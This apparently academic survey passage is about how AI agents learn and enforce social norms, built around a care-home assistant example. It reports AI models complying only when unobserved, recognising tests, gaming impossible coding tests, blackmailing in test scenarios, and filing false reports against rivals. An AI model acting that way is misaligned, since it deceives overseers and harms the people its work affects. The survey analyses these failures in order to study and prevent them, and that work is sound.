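In all these methods, somebody has to decide what the model should learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it should learn standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, rather than anyone's preferences. For example, a good medical receptionist doesn't tell others about a patient's appointment just because they would like to know, but she may tell the nurse. Her role explains both decisions. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution itself, and a later section discusses constitutions that the public helps to choose.

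*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), to which Zhi-Xuan was one of the main contributors, develops this argument. The paper objects that a ranking of options records what someone chose but not why. The ranking is the same whether a person puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. It also can't record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, so it gives no guidance when being honest would not build trust.

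They make a different objection to constitutions and other written values, which is that a model has to interpret the words afresh in each new case, and nothing guarantees that it will do so consistently. Suppose an assistant's principle is to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which the assistant should choose. If a model gives harmful advice, developers can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined them badly.

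Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm without deciding which ones people should hold. One possible restriction is that a norm must be connected to a practice that a community accepts. This would exclude mere trends and principles too vague to help people cooperate. On that view, a system must have acquired the rule "use surnames" in a way that depends on what home A's residents do and accept, not merely have stored the sentence.

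Moral graph elicitation shows how this might work for values. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, and records those criteria rather than slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People with opposing slogans may share some of the criteria.

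Edelman and colleagues' proposal has much less evidence behind it than the methods they criticise. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues used a written constitution to influence a model's conduct in situations the constitution never mentions. Edelman and colleagues can reply that a lower average rate of misbehaviour is not the consistency they want, and that nobody can verify how the model will interpret the text next time.

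But a more structured representation also needs interpretation. Somebody must decide whether "she's out this morning" breaks a receptionist's duty of confidentiality. Edelman and colleagues point to law, which has not only rules but also precedents and procedures for interpreting them. These give people a way to settle disputes, though they don't settle every case beforehand.

Defenders of preferences can say that preferences can capture all of this, since a reward can depend on the role and the reasons as well as the action. Edelman and colleagues accept that this may be possible in principle but say it would require impractically many states. The disagreement is therefore partly about which representation is easier to learn and correct, and experiments could help resolve it.

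Restricting what counts as a value also gives power to whoever sets the restriction. A method that discards "family values" as a slogan may discard something a person sincerely means. Roles raise the same problem. A tutor should explain the exam concepts and a search engine should return what the student asks for, but the role of general-purpose assistant is too new to have settled standards. Until people agree on some, the company that trains the assistant will largely choose them.

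## Making a norm hold when breaking it would pay

The care home's manager now lets the assistant exchange messages with outside firms, on condition that it never tells outsiders about a resident's health. She asks it to book a minibus for Friday's outing. The hire firm has only one left, which it reserves for medical cases. If the assistant mentions Mrs Hall's hospital treatment, the residents will get their outing, and the manager may never learn that it broke her condition.

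Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that current alignment training can't make a model reliably follow a norm when it would gain by breaking it. They use "alignment training" to mean the stage in which developers reward or penalise a model's behaviour, whether a person or another model with a written constitution judges it. They expand the argument of *Norms at a Price* into a list of premises and conclusions, so that critics can say which step they reject.

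### A price and an exclusion

According to the first premise, this training affects a model only through the reward for behaviour that somebody scores. Developers can also change what a model does by editing a written specification, but Baum and colleagues argue that this is not a separate channel, because rewards also shaped how the model responds to the text. One model might treat the rule about health as binding, while another treats it as a clue to what earns reward. The two behave identically wherever someone would notice a departure from the rule.

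The second premise is that a reward can represent a norm only as a price, a cost that the learner sets against its gains. If the booking is worth *g* points, the penalty for disclosure is λ and the chance that someone notices is *p*, disclosure pays whenever

*g* > *p*λ.

If a penalty of 10 points applies 30 per cent of the time, a system loses 3 points on average for each violation, so a violation that earns 4 points still brings a net gain. Raising the penalty to 100 raises the average loss to 30, which is still less than a gain of 50. Even if every violation is detected and penalised, a penalty of 100 is too small to offset a gain of 150.

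For some norms, a penalty is enough. Baum and colleagues accept that a driver in a hurry may occasionally risk a speeding fine. Confidentiality is different, and they use the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to explain why. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz distinguished ordinary reasons for and against an action from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain ordinary ones. One of his examples is a father who has promised to decide about his son's schooling only in the son's interests. If the father chose an expensive school, he couldn't give up his job to write a book. He may care a great deal about the book, but his promise means he must not base the decision on it.

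In the same way, the rule about health stops the outing from counting as a reason to mention Mrs Hall's treatment, whether the outing is worth 4 points or 4 million. Exclusion doesn't make the rule absolute. If a message revealed that someone meant to harm Mrs Hall, the assistant might be right to pass it on, because a norm about protecting people, unlike the assistant's own task, would justify the disclosure.

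Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call the loss of this structure the flattening problem. An ordinary policy is one function that merges what would achieve the goal with what is allowed. This makes it hard to see why the system acted, challenge a particular norm, or verify compliance separately, and the norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

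Baum and colleagues add that flattening loses generality, because a norm forbids a type of action while training scores particular messages. An email can be both "a reply to the minibus firm" and "a disclosure of a resident's health". The norm applies to it as a disclosure, but the penalty applies only to the wordings that somebody flagged.

In one cited experiment, researchers trained a model on tasks whose scoring could be exploited, then gave it harmful requests that it had earlier learned to refuse. When a visible grader rewarded answering, the model answered 29 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent before the training. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse.

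### What the records cannot show

The third premise is that training penalizes a violation only when a reviewer or monitor detects it. Reviewers read only some transcripts, automatic monitors miss some violations, and nobody scores most of what a deployed agent does.

An assistant that always complies with a norm and one that complies only where someone would notice a violation both avoid every penalty. They differ only where a violation would go unnoticed, so a record of penalties cannot distinguish them.

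The care-home robot's training clips had a similar gap, since they fitted both "join the back of the line" and a rule that stopped at eight people. A clip of a longer queue would have shown which rule was right, but an unnoticed violation can't be added to the training data, because recording it means that someone has noticed it. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". For example, if the people with the highest incomes refuse to state them in a survey, more answers from everyone else won't reveal what they earn.

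Developers can test a model in situations staged to look unobserved. A violation is informative, but compliance counts in the model's favour only if it couldn't recognise the test, because some models behave differently when they believe they are observed.

Unpredictable audits help more. If the assistant can't guess which messages the manager will check, every disclosure carries the same expected penalty. The assistant still has reason to disclose when it would gain more than that penalty.

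How far compliance becomes conditional depends on how well the learner can tell the cases apart. Suppose some cue is present on 90 per cent of the occasions when nobody would notice a disclosure, and on 10 per cent of those when somebody would. If people notice 30 per cent of disclosures overall, the chance of notice when the cue is present is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.045.

The expected loss from a penalty of 100 is then about 4.5 points when the cue is present and about 79 when it is absent. The average expected loss of 30 would have deterred a violation that gains 10 points, but that violation is now worthwhile whenever the cue is present, which is on two-thirds of all occasions.

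### How rewarding success can favour the wrong policy

So far the two assistants have done equally well in training. Under the fourth premise their scores differ, because developers also reward a model for completing its task. Suppose they score 1,000 bookings, with 5 points for each success and a 100-point penalty for each disclosure that someone notices. In 900 cases the assistant can find a minibus honestly. In the other 100 it can get one only by making a disclosure, and 70 of those disclosures would go unnoticed.

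| Policy | Reward for success | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Complies only where someone would notice | 4,850 | 0 | 4,850 |
| Discloses whenever it is stuck | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Training makes policies with higher totals more likely, so it favours conditional compliance over full compliance. This happens because of what Baum and colleagues call "goal pressure", which is how strongly training rewards success compared with stopping or handing the decision back. If the assistant earned 4 points for reporting honestly that no minibus was available, the gap between the two policies would shrink from 350 points to 70. At 5 points the gap would disappear, but the assistant could then earn as much by giving up immediately as by finding a minibus. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the reward for stopping lower.

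Baum and colleagues think developers could ease this pressure as models improve, because models could then complete more tasks honestly. They also want companies to report how often their agents stop and hand decisions back. Violations would become rarer, but agents would still have reason to break the norm whenever the gain outweighed the penalty.

The table assumes that the assistant can tell perfectly when someone would notice. An assistant that couldn't tell at all would expect 5 − 30 = −25 points from each disclosure and would learn to comply everywhere. With these rewards, disclosure gains points on average only if the chance of being noticed is below 5 per cent, and the cue in the earlier calculation is just good enough to meet that condition. The argument therefore depends as much on how well the learner can tell when someone would notice as on the rewards, and it gets stronger as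 models become better at recognising tests.

Tasks without an honest solution seem to have the predicted effect. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by violating the specification. Baum and colleagues report that leading models frequently do so, and that stronger models generally do so more often.

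The remaining premises are that deployed agents work mostly unscored, can often tell or influence whether a violation would be discovered, and may gain more from a violation than they ever could in training. Baum and colleagues identify a "prohibitive core" of norms that no gain to the agent's task should outweigh. It includes keeping confidences, staying within granted permissions, leaving oversight mechanisms alone, and getting any required approval before irreversible actions. Because a penalty that gains can outweigh is the wrong form for these norms, and nobody can currently obtain evidence that a model holds them in any other form, they conclude that designers should make the agent unable to take the forbidden actions.

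A critic could accept every step of the argument but the last, since people also rely on colleagues whose private conduct they can't observe. Baum and colleagues answer that a human colleague can be held accountable afterwards and has lasting interests that a sanction can affect, while a trained policy has no such interests.

### Adjustable penalties and strict priorities

Engineers had been looking for ways to keep norms apart from task rewards long before this argument. One is to state the norm as a constraint and let training find the penalty. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, treats harmlessness in this way. In general terms, let *J*(task) be the expected task reward, *J*(viol) the expected number of violations and *d* the number the designers will tolerate. Training maximises

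*J*(task) − λ(*J*(viol) − *d*)

and repeatedly adjusts the penalty, or Lagrange multiplier, by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*(viol) − *d*)),

where η sets the size of the steps. If the limit is 0.01 violations per booking, the actual rate is 0.05 and η is 100, the penalty rises by 4 points in each round.

Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, because training raises it when the gain from a violation exceeds it. But the constraint holds only on average, so the best policy uses its permitted violations where they gain it most, which is the opposite of exclusion. The measured rate also includes only the violations people notice, so if they notice 30 per cent, a measured rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of about 3.3 per cent. Once training ends, the penalty no longer rises when the gain from a violation grows.

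A stricter method ranks the objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) trained agents to maximise one reward and to use a second only to choose among policies that did equally well on the first. Even an infinitesimal improvement on the first objective then outweighs a large one on the second (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). If the first reward penalises violations of a norm, no gain on the second can make up for an extra violation.

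Estimated values almost never tie exactly, however, so the algorithms need a tolerance τ. The agent keeps every action whose estimated first reward is within τ of the best, then chooses among those by the second reward. Suppose τ is 0.05 violations and a disclosure has a 4 per cent chance of being noticed. The disclosure adds only 0.04 expected violations, so the agent will make it to win a booking, however little the booking is worth, because the norm carries no weight among actions within the tolerance.

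Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based algorithms reach the strict ranking if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, but designers generally can't know that difference in advance. For other tolerances, they show that the eventual shortfall on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). With a τ of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, that allows one full violation. Their second family of algorithms, which adjusts the policy directly, enforces the ranking with Lagrange multipliers, so it again relies on adjustable penalties.

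Strict priority can also make an agent useless. In one of their tests, the agent moved through a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes sometimes sent it off course, and the safest algorithm earned no reward. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that some earlier methods could fail to reach the goal. An assistant trained this way might stop sending messages, since any message could reveal something.

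The opposite failure occurred at a simulated road junction with dense traffic. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions much better than an agent acting at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. This is a bad way to fail when the constraint is a norm, because a driver who can't work out how to avoid hitting people should stop.

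Ranking doesn't help with unnoticed violations either. In the minibus table, the assistant that always complies and the one that complies conditionally both have penalties of zero, so they tie on the first reward and the conditional one wins on the second. Baum and colleagues add that a fixed ranking sets in advance which considerations take priority, although safety should override confidentiality in some situations and not in others.

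### Norms written in logic

Formal norms can restore some of the generality that flattening loses. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) trained a simulated robot to buy batteries in a shop. They wrote norms in terms of roles, actions and objects, such as "a buyer must pay at the till". A program checked the robot's history against each norm, classed the norm as fulfilled, violated or neither, and turned changes of status into rewards. Because the norms were written in terms of "buyer" and "goods" rather than a particular robot and battery, the researchers could also apply what the robot had learned to a factory.

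Exclusion is lost when norms are converted into rewards. Tomic and colleagues point out that if each norm has its own reward, a robot may break one and still collect the rewards for the others. They suggest cancelling all rewards after a violation. The penalty is then, in effect, whatever the robot could still have earned, so the deterrent is strong at the start of a task and weakens towards the end.

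Restraining bolts, named after a device that limits droids in Star Wars, use a logic of events over time. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party but can't tell how old anyone is. The bolt is a separate component that has this information. It gives extra reward when every guest gets exactly one drink and one snack and no minor gets alcohol. It also tracks how far the robot has satisfied each rule and passes this information to the robot, so the robot can learn what to do next. The bolt does not physically restrain the robot, which learns to conform only "as much as possible".

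An agent rewarded for complying with a norm may drag out its task to keep collecting the reward. For example, it complies with "if you reveal something, tell the manager" for as long as it reveals nothing. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead. Their method can also handle norms that apply only after the agent has broken another norm, as the duty to tell the manager applies only after the agent has revealed something it shouldn't have. Designers need such norms whenever they can't guarantee perfect compliance.

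Hand-picked penalties are unreliable when norms conflict. A later paper by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, therefore treats each norm as a separate objective and computes the penalties needed to enforce a ranking. Penalties can come close to ruling out violations in a small, closed environment such as a game, but outside a game nobody knows the largest possible gain that a penalty would have to outweigh. The version of Pac-Man in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), for example, has a maximum score of 1,795, so an immediate penalty of 2,000 that always applied would outweigh anything the agent could win.

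The computation is too demanding for large environments, so the Pac-Man study uses trial runs to search for suitable penalties. It also relaxes the ranking, because under a strict one, an agent that always faces some risk of breaking its most important norm may ignore all its other norms and its task. A large improvement on a lesser norm may therefore outweigh a slightly worse result on a more important one. This needn't conflict with exclusion, which allows norms to yield to one another. But the agent's score is part of the same sum, so a large gain in score may outweigh a norm too.

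### Taking the option away

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* argues that a system may balance ethical values, but not norms, against task performance, because complying with a norm is an obligation, not a negotiable preference. It builds on normative supervisors, programs that use explicit norms to work out what an agent may do in its current situation. In the strictest design, the supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The agent then never compares a forbidden action with the others, so it makes no difference how much it would gain by breaking the norm.

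This comes closest to exclusion, but it depends on the supervisor's norms. The same work warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms, for example by creating the circumstances in which an exception applies.

Jahn and colleagues' design, GRACE, has three parts. A moral module uses explicit reasons and priorities to work out which types of action are permissible. The original agent then chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks that action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type. A human adviser can correct the moral module by identifying a mistake and explaining why it was a mistake.

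They illustrate this with an AI therapist whose patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. The module's only relevant rule is to protect private information, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds a rule requiring such reports, which takes priority over privacy. If the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with a rule about respecting patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. Both options then count as permissible, and the choice returns to the original agent, which may consider its own objective. The design therefore excludes that objective only when the ranked rules settle the choice. Jahn and colleagues have built proof-of-concept versions but have not yet measured how much performance the full design gives up.

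Baum and colleagues would place such barriers in the ordinary software through which an agent acts. An assistant without access to Mrs Hall's medical file can't quote from it. Messages to anyone outside an approved list could go through a gate, with a person deciding on exceptions. But the gate must recognise disclosures, and a filter that searches for words like "health" or "hospital" would miss "she has a scan at eleven". Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages reveal someone's health, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It stops nine disclosures, misses one and holds back about 50 harmless messages.

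Baum and colleagues admit that learned detectors are still a weak point, particularly if developers train the agent with the detector in place, because the agent then earns reward for finding the detector's gaps. But a fixed detector behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so engineers can find failures by testing it. They can also make it refer uncertain cases to a person.

Putting an agent behind such a barrier doesn't teach it the norm. Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that a norm must be possible to break, and the barrier prevents the agent from breaking it. The home upholds its confidentiality norm through the assistant, gate and manager together. Baum and colleagues accept this for their core norms. For vaguer norms, such as one against misleading people, nobody can list the forbidden actions in advance, and they concede that developers may have to rely on the agent's trained dispositions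 under continued oversight.

### How far the argument reaches

A neural network can learn to follow a norm even where breaking it would bring no penalty. After many penalties for revealing residents' health, for example, it might stop revealing it altogether. *Norms at a Price* leaves open whether this is likely. A policy that never checks for observers is simpler, which favours full compliance, but language models already have some ability to recognise tests, which makes it easy to learn to comply only when observed. The newer paper argues that inductive biases decide only between policies that fit the data about equally well, and that the conditional policy fits better when breaking the norm would help the model reach its goal.

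That reply is weaker than it sounds. In the minibus example, the conditional policy's advantage is 350 points out of about 4,500, all of it from the 70 cases in which the honest route fails and nobody would notice a disclosure. If such cases are rare, or the cues are poor, a bias towards simple policies could easily outweigh the advantage. Baum and colleagues say they have established the direction of the effect but not its size.

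Supervised training poses a more serious difficulty for the argument. A model that learns from demonstrations or from documents explaining a norm isn't penalised for violations, so the claim about penalties doesn't apply. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that such data contain no more evidence about unnoticed conduct than rewards do. Developers normally combine both kinds of training, and *Teaching Claude Why* found that material about reasons can change conduct in situations it never describes. The argument therefore doesn't show that a finished model holds its norms only as penalties to weigh against rewards. It does show that good behaviour under observation can't establish how the model holds them, and that later rewards for success may push it towards conditional compliance.

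If this pressure is built into training, the large differences between models also need explaining. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which Baum and colleagues cite, tested sixteen leading models on blackmail scenarios like those in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic's later models reportedly score zero, after training on the kinds of documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues tested.

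Baum and colleagues answer that their argument doesn't predict uniform behaviour, because the size of the effect depends on how strongly developers reward success and how often tasks can't be done honestly. They also treat the zero scores as evidence only about situations in which someone would notice a violation. A model that scores zero could be complying, or it could have recognised the test.

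This does limit what a low rate proves. The high rates are easier to interpret, since a model that resorts to blackmail in nearly every test run is breaking the norm even when researchers are watching. The gap between Claude Opus 4 and its successors also suggests that developers' training choices strongly affect behaviour, at least in tests.

An account that fits both high and low rates needs a different kind of test. Researchers could train agents in a simulation whose penalties miss some violations, and keep a separate log, like the one used to calculate sanction regret, that never affects training. They could then vary the reward for success and the agents' ability to tell which violations the penalties miss, and measure how strongly each produces conditional compliance. A deployed model might still behave differently from the simulated agents.

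## Handling norms that change, norms that are bad and learners that shape them

The care home's residents vote to give the window armchairs to whoever has the worst hips, instead of whoever has lived there longest. A robot that learned the old rule perfectly, and followed it even when unobserved, now helps the wrong person into the chair.

### Keeping up with a norm that moves

Engineers can retrain the robot on new verdicts. Suppose staff labelled 500 clips a month for the twenty months before the vote and continue at that rate. If training gives every label equal weight, labels made under the new rule will take twenty months to match the number made under the old one. If labels instead lose half their weight each month, the two groups have equal weight after one month, and the new labels have three-quarters of the weight after two. But all the labels together then carry only as much weight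 as 1,000 labels at full weight, so the robot may forget rules that rarely come up, such as what to do in a fire drill. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided forgetting by freezing their classifier, which would also have kept it from learning the new rule.

Alternatively, the robot can look up the norm when it acts, by reading the notice board, listening for objections or asking someone. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that agents will need to do this, because nobody can load a changing set of norms into them beforehand. A robot that looks up the norm would learn of the vote the same day, but a resident who wants the chair could more easily fool it by claiming that the rule changed last night. One resident's lie wouldn't mislead a robot that changes only through retraining, though that robot would be slower to learn of real changes.

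The robot can look norms up safely only if it knows who has the authority to decide what they are. An identifiable authority also lets a group change its rules without members having to infer the change from each other's behaviour. For example, a legislature can make seat belts compulsory, and after a period of adjustment people wear them.

### Asking an institution for a ruling

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose new authorities of this kind for AI agents, called Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would decide what conduct is acceptable in a given area. AI developers wouldn't choose the members. The community would decide democratically how to select them, much as the law governs how courts pick jurors. Each institution would publish a statement of its norms, a set of example cases with verdicts, and a reward model that any developer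 could use in training. It would also run a live service to answer agents' questions.

In one case, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a particular supplier. The retailers' trade association has set up an institution whose document commits members to resisting political pressure when they choose suppliers. If the official is angry because the supplier opposed their re-election, this general wording may be enough for the agent to ignore the message.

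If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the agent also needs to know whether a court has confirmed the allegation and whether the labour rules are controversial. The example cases may show how to treat such allegations. If they don't, the agent can ask the live service, which either refers the question to a human jury or predicts what a jury would say.

The document and the live rulings can change overnight. The example cases and the reward model affect an agent only when somebody retrains it, so they go out of date just as the staff's clips do. Most live rulings would have to be predictions. If agents ask 10,000 questions a day and juries hear 20, people decide only 0.2 per cent. Jury cases would regularly correct the predictions, but a mistaken prediction would affect every retailer using the service until a jury heard a relevant case.

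### A public vote on a model's principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea earlier by asking 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

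They then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement *s* a consensus score:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*).

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off to keep the 95 highest-scoring ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support rates protects each group from the other, but not a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

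The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and described good behaviour more often than bad. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored about equally on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

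These results don't show that the model obeyed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle. The vote also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The experiment didn't make public votes the standard way to write a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. It credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. A commentary in Lawfare raises the question of which outside actors may have a role in shaping the document.

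### When the learner changes its judges

In the cases so far, people changed their norms for their own reasons. But a robot that lives with people for months can also change what they think. Suppose the residents object to its humming in January, but by June they have stopped noticing it and tell the engineers that humming is fine. The norm may have changed, or months of humming may have worn the residents down.

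Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem for a single person. An ordinary decision problem has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, *R*_θ, where θ now stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a* affects both the next state of the world and the next state of mind, with probability

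T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates each conspiracy theory at −100, but a single one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Suppose the system shows him three, and leaving him alone scores 0. The original Bob rates all three at −300 in total and the converted Bob at +300. If Bob rates each one as he receives it, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the converted Bob's ratings, or the ratings Bob gives at the time, will therefore convert him, while one that maximises the original Bob's ratings will leave him alone.

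The earlier verdict gives bad results in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he ever loses interest. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will request more conspiracy theories each time. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that optimises for his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

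Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. A system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, which pleases users briefly but then makes them lose trust in the system. Using the views people would have developed without the system gives up any improvement the system could bring. Treating one state of mind as the correct one requires someone to choose it. They also propose allowing only behaviour that the person would rate at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. This is the safest of the eight, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

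The designer can't work out which Bob to trust by adding more mathematics, because the same numbers can describe cases that call for opposite answers. If the system were recommending physiotherapy that Bob hated until it started to work, most people would side with the later Bob. Including Bob's state of mind in the state of the world doesn't help either, since the designer still has to decide whose evaluation to maximise.

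Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to a group's changing norms. A group often has accepted ways of changing its mind, so it may provide evidence that Bob can't provide. The residents debated the armchair rule and voted on it, but they just got used to the humming. Engineers will miss that difference if they record only the current verdicts. Engineers could also ask people in a similar home without a robot what they think of humming, to estimate how opinion might have developed without the robot's influence.

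### Conventions that nobody chose

Learners can also influence one another and settle on a shared practice without any person proposing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each game, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five games and weren't told they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15, where each round consisted of many games across the group. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

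Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. For example, Llama-3.1-70B agents choosing between Q and M began with M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to similar histories depending on which letter had come first. Testing an agent before it had interacted with others would not have revealed this bias.

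The researchers then added agents that always used a rival letter, and measured what share of the group these agents had to make up before the rest switched. The share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Choosing a letter has no moral content and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these thresholds may not apply to current agents or to norms that people care about. Still, a care-home chain that put the same model in every robot could end up with practices that no resident or engineer had chosen.

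### Should AI agents punish violators?

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to take part in enforcement, such as by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores court orders. They argue that people will otherwise have less reason to obey the law as AI agents replace human trading partners. For example, in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model, with the figures used earlier, a seller who cheats one buyer gains 55 but loses 81 if both buyers stay away. If an AI purchasing agent replaces the buyer who wasn't cheated and keeps buying, the seller loses only 40.5, so cheating is profitable.

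The main objection is that agents may misuse the power to punish. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused. Half the agents used a model with extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed so many false reports against rivals that well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as badly behaved ones.

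In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agents reported mostly real offenders, because overfishing hurt them too. This suggests that agents' reports are more trustworthy when accuracy serves their own interests.

Checking each report with a small language model helped in every setting. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred liars but also punished honest mistakes. The most reliable method gave each reporter a reputation,

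ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets how heavily failures count. Reports from agents with low reputations carried less weight. With *k* at 3, an agent with three valid and three false reports falls from an initial 0.67 to 0.21. If valid and false reports counted equally, it would fall only to 0.56, so it could keep hiding false reports among true ones. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, though no method was best in all of them. The researchers didn't test what happens if agents learn to deceive the checker.

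Reporting also creates problems that accurate verification can't solve. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, point out that a machine serves at least two parties, its producer and its user. A care-home robot could report the manufacturer for recording residents without their consent, but it could also report what residents do in their own rooms. Slavkovik and colleagues favour letting machines expose wrongdoing, but only within an institution that provides authorised channels, checks each claim and protects against false reports. They restrict their mechanism to reports about the producer and treat disclosures about users as a separate question of confidentiality. They also ask who would be liable for a wrongful report.

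*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for dealings between agents. An agent would report a breach, and once the report was verified, others would restrict their dealings with the offender in proportion to the breach until the offender put things right. It is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an AI agent's later conduct. AI enforcers may also be unreliable when nobody is watching. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, agents with personas punished selfish players 64.8 per cent of the time in public and 48.9 per cent in private.

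Verification matters more for machines than for individual shoppers, because many agents may act on the same information at once. If thousands of purchasing agents drop a supplier over a rumour of unpaid taxes, the firm could go bankrupt before a court hears the case. The boycott model supports joint punishment only when buyers share a classification, and a rumour doesn't provide one. Refusing to deal with firms that a court has found guilty is therefore much easier to defend than letting agents act on their own suspicions.

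### Guard rails against a harmful norm

Suppose the residents decide that nobody may sit with Mr Osei at tea, and scold anyone who does. When they scolded him over the armchair, they had misapplied their own rule, but this new rule is cruel even when they apply it correctly. A robot that is good at learning local norms will learn this one too, and leave him to sit alone.

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. Olson argues that a system whose norms come entirely from its data is right only by luck, since it would have learned the opposite just as readily from worse data. Cleaning the data doesn't solve this, because a system that keeps learning will keep receiving bad data.

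Olson's remedy is to give the learner a few very general moral principles that no data can overturn, such as a principle against harming others. The learner then distinguishes what this population thinks people should do from what the learner itself should accept. The residents' scolding is evidence only of what the population thinks. The learner accepts a moral norm only if it can justify that norm from its principles. It can still adopt conventions such as dress codes from the people around it, because these have no deeper justification.

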